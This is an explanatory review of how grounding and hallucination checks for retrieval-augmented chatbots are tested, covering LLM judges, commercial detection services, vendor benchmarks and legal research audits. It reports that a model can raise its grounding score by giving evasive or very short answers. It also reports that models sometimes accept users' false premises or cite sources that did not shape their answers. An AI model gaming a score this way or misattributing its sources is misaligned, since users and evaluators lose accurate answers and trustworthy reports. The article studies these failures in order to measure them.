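The Ragas faithfulness score follows human ratings fairly well. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) compared Ragas scores, with GPT-5.1 as the judge, to ratings from two experts. The experts rated 50 answers from 0 to 1 for how well the retrieved text supported them.

| Comparison | Two experts | Ragas and first expert | Ragas and second expert |
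|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of scores (Pearson) | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Correlation of rankings (Kendall) | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Ragas was within 0.1 of the first expert's rating for 54% of the answers, compared with 80% for the second expert. With only 50 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.83 is about 0.72 to 0.90. The rank correlations are lower, which suggests that Ragas separates clearly good answers from clearly bad ones better than it orders answers of similar quality.

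The score also depends on the judge. When Levy and colleagues scored 80 answers with both GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two scores were within 0.1 for 66% of the answers, and the ranking correlation was only 0.38. On another 220 examples, Claude Opus 4.7's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.44 with the main judge's. Tamber and colleagues found similar differences with FaithJudge. Of Gemini 2.0 Flash's 511 answers, Gemini itself flagged 31 (6%), o3-mini flagged 52 (10%) and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 71 (14%).

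Long answers tend to get lower faithfulness scores. Levy and colleagues asked for a short, a neutral and a detailed answer to each of 50 questions, using the same retrieved text. The short answers averaged 40 tokens and scored 0.82, while the detailed ones averaged 249 tokens and scored 0.64. After a statistical correction for length, the detailed answers had the highest average score. A developer could raise a chatbot's score by shortening its answers, without making it any better at using its sources.

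On RAGTruth, LLM judges disagreed with the human labels far more. Mulakkayala and colleagues gave three judges the 916 answers that their trained detector had flagged, including 176 that the annotators had marked as clean. The judges had to highlight any unsupported passage, and an answer with at least one highlight counted as hallucinated.

| Judge | Clean answers wrongly flagged | Agreement with human labels (kappa) |
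|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 74.4% | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.4% | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 97.7% | 0.03 |

These false alarm rates don't apply to ordinary answers, because another detector had already wrongly flagged all 176 clean answers. They were probably harder to judge than most, and some may contain errors that the annotators missed. In Tamber and colleagues' test, which used RAGTruth summaries that weren't selected this way, GPT-4o reached a balanced accuracy of 85.1% with its better prompt. Using an LLM judge to confirm another detector's flags is risky because it may repeat many of the same false alarms.

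Mulakkayala and colleagues also split the 916 answers into claims and had Qwen 2.5 32B estimate the probability that the source supported each one. On the 6,921 claims they could match to the human highlights, these estimates had an AUROC of 0.881. At a threshold of 0.5, the model flagged 86% of the unsupported claims, but annotators had judged only 40% of the flagged claims to be unsupported. Only 17% of all the claims were unsupported, so flagging 27% of the supported claims by mistake produced more wrong flags than correct ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 increased the share of correct flags to only 46%.

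Wrong flags do more damage if software acts on them automatically. Mulakkayala and colleagues tested software that deleted or replaced flagged claims, and it changed 83.5% of the 176 clean answers. It also made the answers look better to all three judges, because judges find less to object to in an answer with fewer statements.

### Errors planted in the source

More recent judges did better in a July 2026 test with hidden contradictions. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) used a language model to change a fact in the source passages. In one case, it changed a 48% rise in attendance at women's professional basketball games to 35%. Another model answered the question from the altered passages, often repeating the false figure. A judge then compared the answer with the original passages without knowing about the change.

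This design produces natural-sounding answers with a known error. The test used 275 altered sets of passages, with GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each acting as both writer and judge. When an answer repeated only the planted error, the judges flagged it in 85% of their verdicts, compared with 67% when the answer gave both the original and the altered fact. Most of these errors change a specific fact that the source states plainly, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the judges detect subtle shifts in meaning.

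The judges also flagged answers without the planted error in 19% of verdicts. The labels recorded only whether that error was present, while the judges were looking for any error. A person who reviewed 25 of these cases found no clear false alarms. In 22, the judge had found a different error, two had the wrong label and one was unclear. In one of the 22, the answer avoided the planted claim but attributed an accounting rule to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, while the source attributed it to another body.

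The review was small and had only one reviewer. GPT-5.4 produced the main labels and was also one of the judges, which may have favoured it. Still, the result shows that incomplete labels can cause most of a judge's apparent false alarms. They could also explain some of the disagreement on RAGTruth, though nobody has checked those cases in this way.

Selvam and Ghosh mainly wanted to know whether judges miss errors by their own model. They compared all three judges' verdicts on the same answers. A judge detected the planted errors in its own model's answers about as often as the other two judges did, and the difference of 0.5 percentage points could easily be due to chance. This is reassuring for developers who use the same model to generate and judge answers, at least for clear factual contradictions.

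### Preventing evasive answers from winning

A model can get a high grounding score by giving very little information. If a bank customer asks about a fee and the chatbot replies, "Please see our fee schedule", almost nothing in the reply could be unsupported. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a model summarizing an article could similarly avoid hallucinations by copying the whole article. Their original leaderboard tracks refusals by counting responses of five words or fewer, which would miss a longer evasive reply.

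FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark that tests whether models answer from long documents, judges each answer in two steps. LLM judges first decide whether the answer adequately addresses the user's request. They disqualify any answer that doesn't, however well the document supports it. They then decide whether the document supports the remaining answers. The original version combined the verdicts of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to reduce the effect of any judge's bias towards its own answers.

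The invented results below illustrate how much the first step can matter. Each chatbot receives 100 questions. If nobody checks whether a reply answers the question, every evasive reply counts as grounded.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question, grounded | 92 | 39 |
| Answers the question, ungrounded | 8 | 1 |
| Evades the question | 0 | 60 |
| Score for grounding alone | 92% | 99% |
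| Score with both steps | 92% | 39% |

FaithJudge's judge also marks invalid responses, such as replies that don't meaningfully summarise the article, and its leaderboard counts them as hallucinations. Models therefore gain nothing by evading the task, but the published hallucination rate includes some answers that contain no unsupported statement. Keeping the verdicts on validity and grounding separate, as FACTS Grounding does before it calculates the final score, lets developers see whether a model is evading the task or making unsupported statements.

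## Tests of commercial grounding checks

Most head-to-head tests of commercial grounding checks come from companies that sell a competing or related product. These companies choose the test data, the definition of a hallucination and often the thresholds, so they can favour their own tools without misreporting any result. Their tests are still useful because academic comparisons rarely include the Amazon, Microsoft and Google services.

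### Independent evidence

The closest thing to an independent test is in *HalluDetect* (2025), which introduced an academic detector for legal chatbots and compared it with Vectara's HHEM 2.1 and with LettuceDetect. HHEM detected 98% of the hallucinations, but only 28% of its flags were correct. It may have flagged statements that made sense only with the earlier messages, because the conversations had several turns and HHEM evaluates one turn at a time. The low precision is consistent with HHEM's weak results in the legal test at Thomson Reuters.

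In *Evaluating Contextual Grounding in Agentic RAG Chatbots with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, Caylent, a consultancy that builds software on Amazon's cloud, reports on a chatbot for a legal services firm. Amazon's check worked well on short, isolated questions. Over longer conversations its grounding scores fell, even for well-grounded answers and even when the software supplied all the earlier messages and documents. Caylent gives no figures, though it has little reason to criticize Amazon's check. The check's tier may have been the cause, since AWS says that Classic, the default, doesn't support conversational uses.

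Caylent replaced a commercial grounding check with Claude as a judge and found Claude's scores more stable. But its sample prompt combines support, relevance and completeness into a single score, so a fully supported answer could score low for being incomplete.

Two other products did much better in Ermut's *AI Hallucination Detection Tools*, a test for the analyst site AIMultiple updated in June 2026. W&B Weave correctly classified 91% of 100 answers, half of which were hallucinated, and Arize Phoenix 90%. That difference of one answer is too small to show which product is better. The test included none of the cloud providers' grounding services.

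### PlaceboBench

The widest comparison is Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison*, a 2026 test of seven tools, including the company's own. It uses PlaceboBench, a set of 69 questions that healthcare professionals had sent to drug information centres. Seven language models answered each question from European Medicines Agency documents, which gave 483 answers. People marked every passage that the documents didn't support. Depending on the model, between 24% and 65% of answers contained at least one of these naturally occurring errors.

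| Tool | Whole answers classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Blue Guardrails | 94.4% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 62.3% |
| Ragas, with GPT-5.2 as judge | 62.0% |
| *Flagging nothing* | *about 55%* |
| Vectara HHEM | 53.6% |
| *Flagging everything* | *about 45%* |

MiniCheck and the Microsoft and Google services scored between Vectara and Amazon. Blue Guardrails compares the tools with a program that flags every answer, which would be right about 45% of the time. A program that flags nothing is a harder baseline to beat, because it would be right about 55% of the time. Vectara's model scored below this harder baseline by about seven answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *HalluScan* (2026), another benchmark of detection methods, includes a baseline of this kind, which gives every answer the more common label.

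The way Blue Guardrails set the thresholds may have lowered some of the accuracy figures. For Amazon, Ragas and Vectara, it tried different thresholds on the test answers and kept the one with the highest F1. Flagging every answer would give an F1 of about 0.62 on this data, so choosing by F1 can lead to a threshold that flags most answers, including good ones. If Blue Guardrails had chosen the thresholds for accuracy instead, none of the three tools could have scored much below 55%, because a low enough threshold flags nothing, and flagging nothing is correct for about 55% of these answers.

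Tuning on the test answers also makes the F1 scores look better than they would on new answers. FlowX, another software company, avoided this in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026). It used RAGTruth's 15,090 training answers to choose the threshold for a simple grounding check, then applied that threshold unchanged to the 2,700 test answers.

Microsoft's result comes from only 294 of the 483 answers, because the service couldn't process source texts longer than 55,000 characters. Those 294 were probably easier to check than the rest. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested five detectors and found that their F1 was 0.09 to 0.23 lower when the source was longer than 5,000 characters. All five also did much worse on natural errors than on HaluEval's constructed ones.

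Long documents and natural errors could therefore explain part of the gap between PlaceboBench and research benchmarks. In *HalluGuard* (2025), for example, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck had an average balanced accuracy of 77.4%, slightly above GPT-4o's 75.9%. On PlaceboBench, MiniCheck's plain accuracy was at most 62.3%.

Four of the tools also mark the unsupported passages within an answer. On this task, Blue Guardrails reports an F1 of 92.3% for its own tool and 22% to 24% for MiniCheck, Microsoft and Google. MiniCheck works sentence by sentence, so it can lose precision by marking a whole sentence where the annotators marked two words. The loss depends on how the scoring treats partial overlaps.

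Blue Guardrails' own tool is an agent built on a language model, and its lead is plausible because LLM judges have also been among the most accurate checks in academic comparisons. But Ragas also used a recent language model as judge and scored 32 percentage points lower. Blue Guardrails built both the benchmark and the winning tool, so the annotation rules and the tool may share a definition of hallucination that the rival tools don't use. An outside group needs to confirm the 94.4% figure on documents that Blue Guardrails did not choose.

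### Guardrails AI's index and Shelf's test of Azure

Guardrails AI, which offers software for adding checks to AI applications, also ranks its own product first. Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* gives these scores:

| Tool | Score |
|---|---|
| Guardrails AI ProvenanceLLM | 0.766 |
| Bespoke Labs MiniCheck | 0.752 |
| Microsoft groundedness detection | 0.648 |
| Vectara HHEM | 0.632 |
| Google grounded generation | 0.496 |

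The data consists of 693 samples in seven error categories. The largest category, with 128 samples, is "intrinsic entity error", which would normally mean naming a person or thing that contradicts the source. The index doesn't explain how the errors were produced. It labels the scores only "Metric", so a reader can't tell whether 0.5 is the score for random guessing or whether the scores account for false alarms. The listed response times, from 0.5 to 4.3 milliseconds, are far too short for calls to a cloud service, so the unit is probably seconds.

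Guardrails AI recommends ProvenanceLLM for finance, law and healthcare, and its own version of MiniCheck for chatbots. The index has too little documentation to support either recommendation.

Shelf, which sells software for managing the documents that AI systems answer from, reported its data preparation and counts in much more detail. Shelf's *Exposing the Limitations of Azure Groundedness Service in Detecting Hallucinations* describes a test on 1,000 questions from AdversarialQA, a dataset of deliberately difficult questions about short passages. Shelf shuffled the answers to 250 of the questions, so nearly all of those 250 had another question's answer.

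| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 250 shuffled answers | 88 | 162 |
| 750 original answers | 33 | 717 |

Microsoft's service caught 35% of the shuffled answers and wrongly flagged 4% of the original ones. Of the answers it flagged, 73% were correctly flagged. The detection rate is surprisingly low for such crude errors. Sinha's much simpler check caught about 95% of swapped answers with no false alarms, though on a different dataset.

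Some of the misses may be due to short answers. Answers in datasets of this kind are often just a name, a date or a short phrase, and software can't check an answer like "1912" against a source without the question. Shelf's description of the service lists only the answer and the source as inputs. If Shelf left out the question, the test was much harder than checking a chatbot's full sentences, and 35% would underestimate how well the service works in normal use.

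Shelf also compares the F1 of 47% for Microsoft's service with 63% for GPT-4 and 79% for a trained Llama model. The GPT-4 and Llama scores come from RAGTruth, where the answers are longer, the errors are natural and the share of bad answers is different. The comparison therefore can't show that either model is better than Microsoft's service.

Even the order of the tools differs across the three company tests. Google's service did better than Vectara's model on PlaceboBench but worse in Guardrails AI's index. Microsoft's service classified 80.5% of Shelf's answers correctly but at most 62.3% of PlaceboBench's. The 80.5% is only 5.5 points above the 75% that flagging nothing would have scored on Shelf's data. *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, Mozilla.ai's documentation for its own collection of guardrails, sensibly treats two scores as comparable only if they come from the same version of the same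 dataset and the same test setup.

### How many flags are right

Flags are less reliable when bad answers are rare, so even a fair test can mislead a buyer whose chatbot is wrong less often than the answers in the test set. In Sinha's test on HaluEval, GPT-4o mini caught 67% of bad answers and wrongly flagged 7% of good ones. The table applies these rates to 2,000 answers from a chatbot that is rarely wrong and from one that is often wrong.

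| | 5% of answers are bad | 30% of answers are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers flagged | 67 of 100 | 402 of 600 |
| Good answers flagged | 133 of 1,900 | 98 of 1,400 |
| Flags that are right | 67 of 200 (34%) | 402 of 500 (80%) |
| Bad answers among those that pass | 33 of 1,800 (2%) | 198 of 1,500 (13%) |

In general, if b is the share of answers that are bad, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

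share of flags that are right = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

For the chatbot that is rarely wrong, two flags in three are mistakes, so blocking every flagged answer would withhold 133 good answers to stop 67 bad ones. A bank might accept that for questions about fees if the software passes the customer to a member of staff, but probably not for every question. For the other chatbot, most blocked answers are bad, but so are about one in eight of the answers that still reach customers.

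In Shelf's test, a quarter of the answers were bad by design, and 73% of the service's flags were right. By the same formula, if only 5% of the answers were bad and the detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, about 30% of the flags would be right.

*ORION Grounded in Context* (2025), a paper from Deepchecks, which sells its own grounding check, reports RAGTruth results for TruLens, an open-source evaluation tool. In question answering, TruLens caught 92.5% of the bad answers, but only 22.8% of its flags were right. In texts written from business data, it caught 96.5%, and 66.9% of its flags were right. Its flags were right more often in the second task mainly because RAGTruth's models made unsupported statements far more often when they wrote from data.

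AWS suggests that a finance application may need a high threshold, which would normally block more good answers too. The detection rate at a given threshold can vary between datasets. Sinha warns that a threshold of 0.5 might catch 90% of hallucinations in one dataset and 60% in another.

### What makers publish and what buyers have to measure

Amazon launched its check on July 10, 2024, and announced it in *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations* (2024). According to AWS, the check filters over 75% of hallucinated responses. This figure is not enough to judge the check without a false alarm rate, because software that blocked three-quarters of all answers at random would also stop about 75% of the hallucinated ones. On PlaceboBench, the check's accuracy was 62.3%. If it caught 75% of the hallucinated answers there, it must also have wrongly flagged almost half of the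 good ones.

In an earlier version of its documentation, Microsoft said that the service would accept text in languages other than English but that the company couldn't guarantee the same accuracy for them.

IBM published more for its Granite Guardian models. *Granite Guardian* (2024) reports AUROC for the 8-billion-parameter model and three rival models on each dataset in TRUE, a collection of grounding tests. IBM's model averaged 0.854, the second highest of the four. Buyers can check the results for datasets similar to their own material, but they can't tell from an AUROC how many good answers a particular threshold will block.

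A buyer therefore has to test the check on their own chatbot's answers. A random sample works poorly if errors are rare. At an error rate of 5%, 200 answers would contain only about ten bad ones, and a check that caught seven of them could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

It takes less work to sample flagged and passed answers separately. Suppose that the check has flagged 200 of 2,000 answers, as in the first column of the table. Staff could read 100 of the flagged answers and 300 of the passed ones, comparing each with its source:

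1. They find about 34 bad answers among the 100 flagged ones, which suggests about 67 in all 200.
2. They find five or six bad answers among the 300 that passed, which suggests about 33 in all 1,800.
3. The check has therefore caught about 67 of 100 bad answers, a detection rate of 67%.
4. It has flagged about 133 of 1,900 good answers, a false alarm rate of 7%.

The second step is the least certain. The estimated detection rate would be 79% if the 300 passed answers happened to include three bad ones, and 55% if they included nine. Reading more of the passed answers would narrow that range. If staff also use the sample to choose a threshold, they need a new sample to measure how well the threshold works.

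*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HallOumi, a publicly available grounding classifier, to test whether the cited web pages supported 12,175 medical statements in Google's AI-written search summaries. The researchers coded 100 statements by hand and agreed with HallOumi on 81. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, they found support where HallOumi had found none. They therefore treated HallOumi's support rates as lower bounds and reported a rate corrected for its mistakes.

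## When supported answers are false and unsupported answers are true

A grounding check compares an answer only with its source, so even a perfect check would pass some false answers and flag some true ones. How often this happens depends on how reliable the sources are and how much the model adds from memory.

In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above some search results, showed users advice to eat at least one small rock a day. The advice came from a satirical *Onion* article that a geological software company had republished on its website. A grounding check would probably have passed this answer, because the source contained the same advice.

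A supported answer can be false because its source is out of date, answers a different question or, more rarely, is satire. Legal research runs into the first two problems because courts overrule earlier decisions and the law varies from place to place.

### The Stanford audit of legal research tools

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, audited three commercial tools that answer legal questions from retrieved documents. One vendor, LexisNexis, had advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations". In spring 2024, the researchers ran 202 questions. They had registered the questions in advance, so they could not select the ones the tools got wrong. The set included 80 general research questions, 70 that depended on the place or date, 30 that asked for simple facts and 22 that contained a false premise. Three people graded the answers by hand. A fourth regraded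 a sample of 48 and agreed with the first grade 85% of the time.

An answer counted as hallucinated if it was false or "misgrounded", meaning correct but citing a source that doesn't support it or doesn't apply. For example, an answer might correctly state that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cite *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

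| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4, working without documents, hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), a review on LLRX, a website about legal research and technology. Retrieval therefore reduced hallucinations but did not come close to eliminating them. The questions were deliberately difficult, so the rates don't estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use.

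The audit's first version covered Practical Law but not Westlaw's main research tool. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) objected that the two products differ greatly. Thomson Reuters, which owns both, had refused the researchers access to the Westlaw tool three times. It gave them access after they published, and the Westlaw tool had the highest hallucination rate of the three legal tools.

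Magesh and colleagues use "grounded" more strictly than most computer scientists do. If a tool cites a case from the wrong state, they call the answer misgrounded even if the case fully supports the tool's claim. An ordinary grounding check would pass that answer. Their analysis of what caused the hallucinations therefore gives a rough idea of how many such a check could catch. Columns add up to more than 100% where a hallucination had several causes.

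| Contributing cause, as a share of hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply (wrong place, court or law, or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model made an error of reasoning or fact | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

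Grounding checks are best suited to catching errors with the third cause. In one such error, Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the game *Second Life*, but the cited passage only described an announcement by the defendant, which ran the game. Carefully comparing the answer with the passage would reveal the mistake.

The second cause is much harder for a grounding check to detect. Together, the table and the hallucination rates imply that inapplicable sources contributed to roughly 6% to 8% of each tool's answers. A perfect check would probably pass only some of these answers, because the tool may also have misread some of the sources.

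Lexis+ AI relied on the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws in one answer, although the US Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real and still valid case that described the old standard. The researchers had run this question as a trial, so it doesn't count towards the error rates. In response to a question about bankruptcy deadlines, Lexis+ AI described a case about tax court deadlines. A similarity-based relevance check might pass that answer too, since the question and the answer are both about legal deadlines.

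The result sometimes depends on how much of the source the check receives. Lexis+ AI generated an answer stating that a new Missouri law made unauthorised camping on state land a crime, and cited *Byrd v. State*. The court described that law in its opinion but then struck it down. A check that received only the description of the law would probably accept the answer, while one that received the whole opinion could reject it.

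### Newer tests of legal tools

The audit is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of particular products. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) recommends caution because the flaws appear to be in older versions. LLRX reports that the company Vals AI tested a different group of legal tools in July 2025, and they answered 78% to 81% of its questions accurately. ChatGPT with web search scored 80%, and human lawyers scored 69%. Accuracy fell by 14 points on questions that required a survey of the law in all 50 states.

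These scores can't be compared directly with the Stanford figures because the questions and products were different. They also measure only accuracy, so they don't show how many of the wrong answers had a source that appeared to support them. The drop on 50-state surveys suggests that questions spanning many jurisdictions were still difficult in 2025.

Retrieving current documents can correct a model's outdated knowledge. In a 2025 study of law exams, according to LLRX, OpenAI's o3 applied the *Chevron* doctrine, a rule about how courts treat government agencies' readings of the law. The Supreme Court had overruled the doctrine in June 2024, a month after the model's training data ended. A grounding check could flag that answer only if the source documents included the new decision.

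### True facts that the source leaves out

Researchers have debated how to treat true but unsupported statements since before chatbots became popular. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) noted that they disagreed on whether a summary may include information that is not in its source. The paper accepted such information if it was true and improved the summary.

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, measured how often details missing from the source article were true. They examined every name, date, number and similar detail in 800 news summaries by BART, a leading summarisation model at the time. If the article didn't support a detail, they looked for evidence elsewhere, for example on Wikipedia.

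| Label | Details | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Unsupported but true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Unsupported and not shown to be true | 421 | 14.8% |
| Misrepresents something in the article | 55 | 1.9% |

A perfect grounding check would flag all 917 details in the last three groups, and 48% of those details were true. The real share may be slightly higher, because details that nobody could confirm or disprove went into the third group.

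In one example, the article mentions only "Mr Juncker", while the summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". A strict check flags the title and first name because they aren't in the article, but many readers would find them helpful, especially those who don't follow European politics.

In other settings, such additions would be unwelcome. A doctor who asks for a summary of a patient's record needs to know what the record contains, and a diagnosis added from elsewhere could mislead even if it were correct. A bank may want its chatbot to use only text that its compliance staff have approved. The figures from Cao and colleagues also support a strict rule against unsupported additions where errors are serious, because about half of the details that BART added were false or could not be confirmed.

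They also tried to separate the true additions from the rest automatically. One model estimated how probable each detail was from the surrounding summary alone, and another used the article as well. A simple classifier then predicted whether each detail was true from the two probabilities and whether the detail appeared in the article. It was right 91% of the time, a modest improvement over labelling every detail true, which would have been right about 85% of the time.

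In more recent data, true additions appear to make up a smaller share of unsupported content. Of the 547 FaithBench summaries that annotators labelled as unwanted, questionable or benign, 84 (15%) were benign, meaning unsupported by the article but consistent with general knowledge. This share is not directly comparable with that of Cao and colleagues, because they counted single details, while the FaithBench figure is a count of whole summaries from a deliberately difficult set.

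*HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026), a set of Arabic test questions, still classes unsupported content as a "faithfulness" hallucination even when it is correct. It puts statements that contradict verifiable knowledge in a separate category. Having two labels lets a developer decide whether to block correct but unsupported content, which a single hallucination score doesn't allow.

### When the documents don't contain the answer

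A model is more likely to need its own knowledge if the search has failed to find the answer. To study this, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorted questions by whether the retrieved documents contained enough information to answer them. The paper counts documents as sufficient if they support a plausible answer, even a wrong one. For example, if the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

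The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to do the sorting, and it was right on 93% of 115 difficult examples that people had labelled. In Musique, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the documents were insufficient for 55.4% of the questions sampled.

When the documents were insufficient, leading models of the time still answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases. In the rest, they generally gave wrong answers more often than they declined to answer, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more cautious than the others.

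Supplying documents also made the models decline to answer less often. Some of this decrease is desirable, because the table includes questions whose documents were sufficient to answer them as well as questions whose documents were not.

| Model | Declined without documents | Declined with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

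Joren and colleagues think that most of the correct answers given without sufficient documents came from the models' training. Others were lucky guesses, for example on yes-or-no questions or on which of two bands has more members. In some cases, the documents contained only part of the answer and the rest came from the model's training. One question was about an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* who had also played a role in a television series. The documents listed the film's cast but not their television roles, so the model had to recall those from training.

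A grounding check should flag most answers that a model draws from its training rather than from the source text, including the correct ones. A bank would probably accept losing those correct answers, because a model is unlikely to have learned the bank's current fees in training. For a general-knowledge assistant, blocking every such answer would remove many correct ones.

Joren and colleagues combined the label for whether the documents were sufficient with the model's own estimate of its confidence, and withheld answers with a low combined score. Among the answers still given, the share that were correct was up to about 10% higher than when they used confidence alone. The benefit was smaller for models that were often wrong, and the smallest model gained nothing on Musique.

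These rates describe models from 2024 and should not be used to predict how current ones behave. A 2025 evaluation of tools for company lawyers found a related failure, according to LLRX: the AI made up an answer when a contract's liability cap had been blacked out. Most of the tools also accepted the premise of leading questions about an obligation that the contract didn't contain. The tools tested were also from 2024 and included ChatGPT with GPT-4o.

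### Citations that don't show where an answer came from

A source can support an answer without having influenced it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. The model has already learned that the answer is Berlin, finds a document that supports this, and cites it. The citation is correct, but the model would have given the same answer without the document. The model might also cite a document about Berlin's nightlife just because it contains the word "Berlin", even if that document doesn't support the answer.

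Some systems are designed to write the answer first and then search for documents to cite. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's tool did something similar. It sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suggest that the tool added citations in a second step and left out any case that Westlaw's database had marked as no longer good law. If so, this filter left the error in the answer but removed the citation that could have alerted readers to it.

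Wallat and colleagues ran an experiment on Command R+, a model that its developer, Cohere, had trained for RAG:

1. The model answered real search questions from five documents and cited them.
2. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another document.
3. The model answered again with the altered document among its sources.
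4. The researchers counted how often it now cited the altered document for that phrase.

The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document had been chosen at random. It did so in 57% of cases when it had previously considered the document relevant without citing it, and in 55% when it had cited the document for something else. These percentages cover only the roughly two-thirds of cases in which the phrase appeared in the new answer.

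The paper's abstract reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but this figure refers to documents that the researchers had altered to attract a citation, and doesn't estimate the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The experiment covers only one model, and nobody observed how that model produced its answers. Citing a relevant document that now contains the right phrase could be poor citation practice even if the model had read the original source. The results do show that matching words can attract a citation with little evidence behind it.

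How the model arrived at a claim may not matter to a reader who only wants to verify that claim, provided the cited document supports it. It matters more to a developer who wants to predict future answers. Suppose a bank's chatbot scores well on grounding because it already knows most of the answers in a test. That score is weak evidence of how it will handle a new product that appears only in the bank's documents. A better test is to change a fact in the source and see whether the answer changes too.

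Bouke's method of removing one passage at a time looks similar, but the language models used for scoring in the tests had not written the answers. The method can therefore suggest which passage supports a sentence, but it can't show which passage the original model used.

### Grounding, quality and the case for checking sources

How highly people rate an answer can also differ from how well its sources support it. *Seeing Through the MIRAGE* (Martin, Walden and colleagues, 2025) compared the two for articles that AI systems had written from videos. Some annotators checked each claim against the videos. Three others rated the articles on a single scale from 1 to 5 that covered accuracy, completeness, coherence, relevance and fluency.

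The rankings by grounding and by overall quality agreed very little. Their average Kendall correlation was 0.12, and for one of the three quality raters it was slightly negative. The correlation was 0.66 when annotators instead compared the claims with a reference article, counting both accurate and missing information. The comparison covered three versions of one system on ten topics, so the exact figures are uncertain, and articles based on text might give different results.

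User ratings and grounding checks can't replace each other, because an article can be well written but contain unsupported claims, or be fully supported but leave out most of what a reader wants.

Bouke defends measuring grounding instead of truth because a RAG system "promises to answer from its passages". A bank customer who asks about a fee wants the bank's own figure, and the system would break that promise if it gave a different figure drawn from the model's memory, even if that figure were right. Any automatic test of truth would also need evidence to compare the answer with, and someone would have to decide whether that evidence was reliable.

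Grounding also gives a reviewer a source document to inspect. If an answer cites last year's fee schedule, a staff member can open the document, see that it is out of date and replace it, which should correct later answers to the same question. When an error comes from the model's memory, there is no document to correct.

Answers from Westlaw's tool averaged 350 words, and Magesh and colleagues point out that a lawyer would have to check every statement and citation, which could cancel much of the time the tool saves. The lawyer would also have to confirm that each cited case was still good law in the right court, which requires information the cited passage may not contain.
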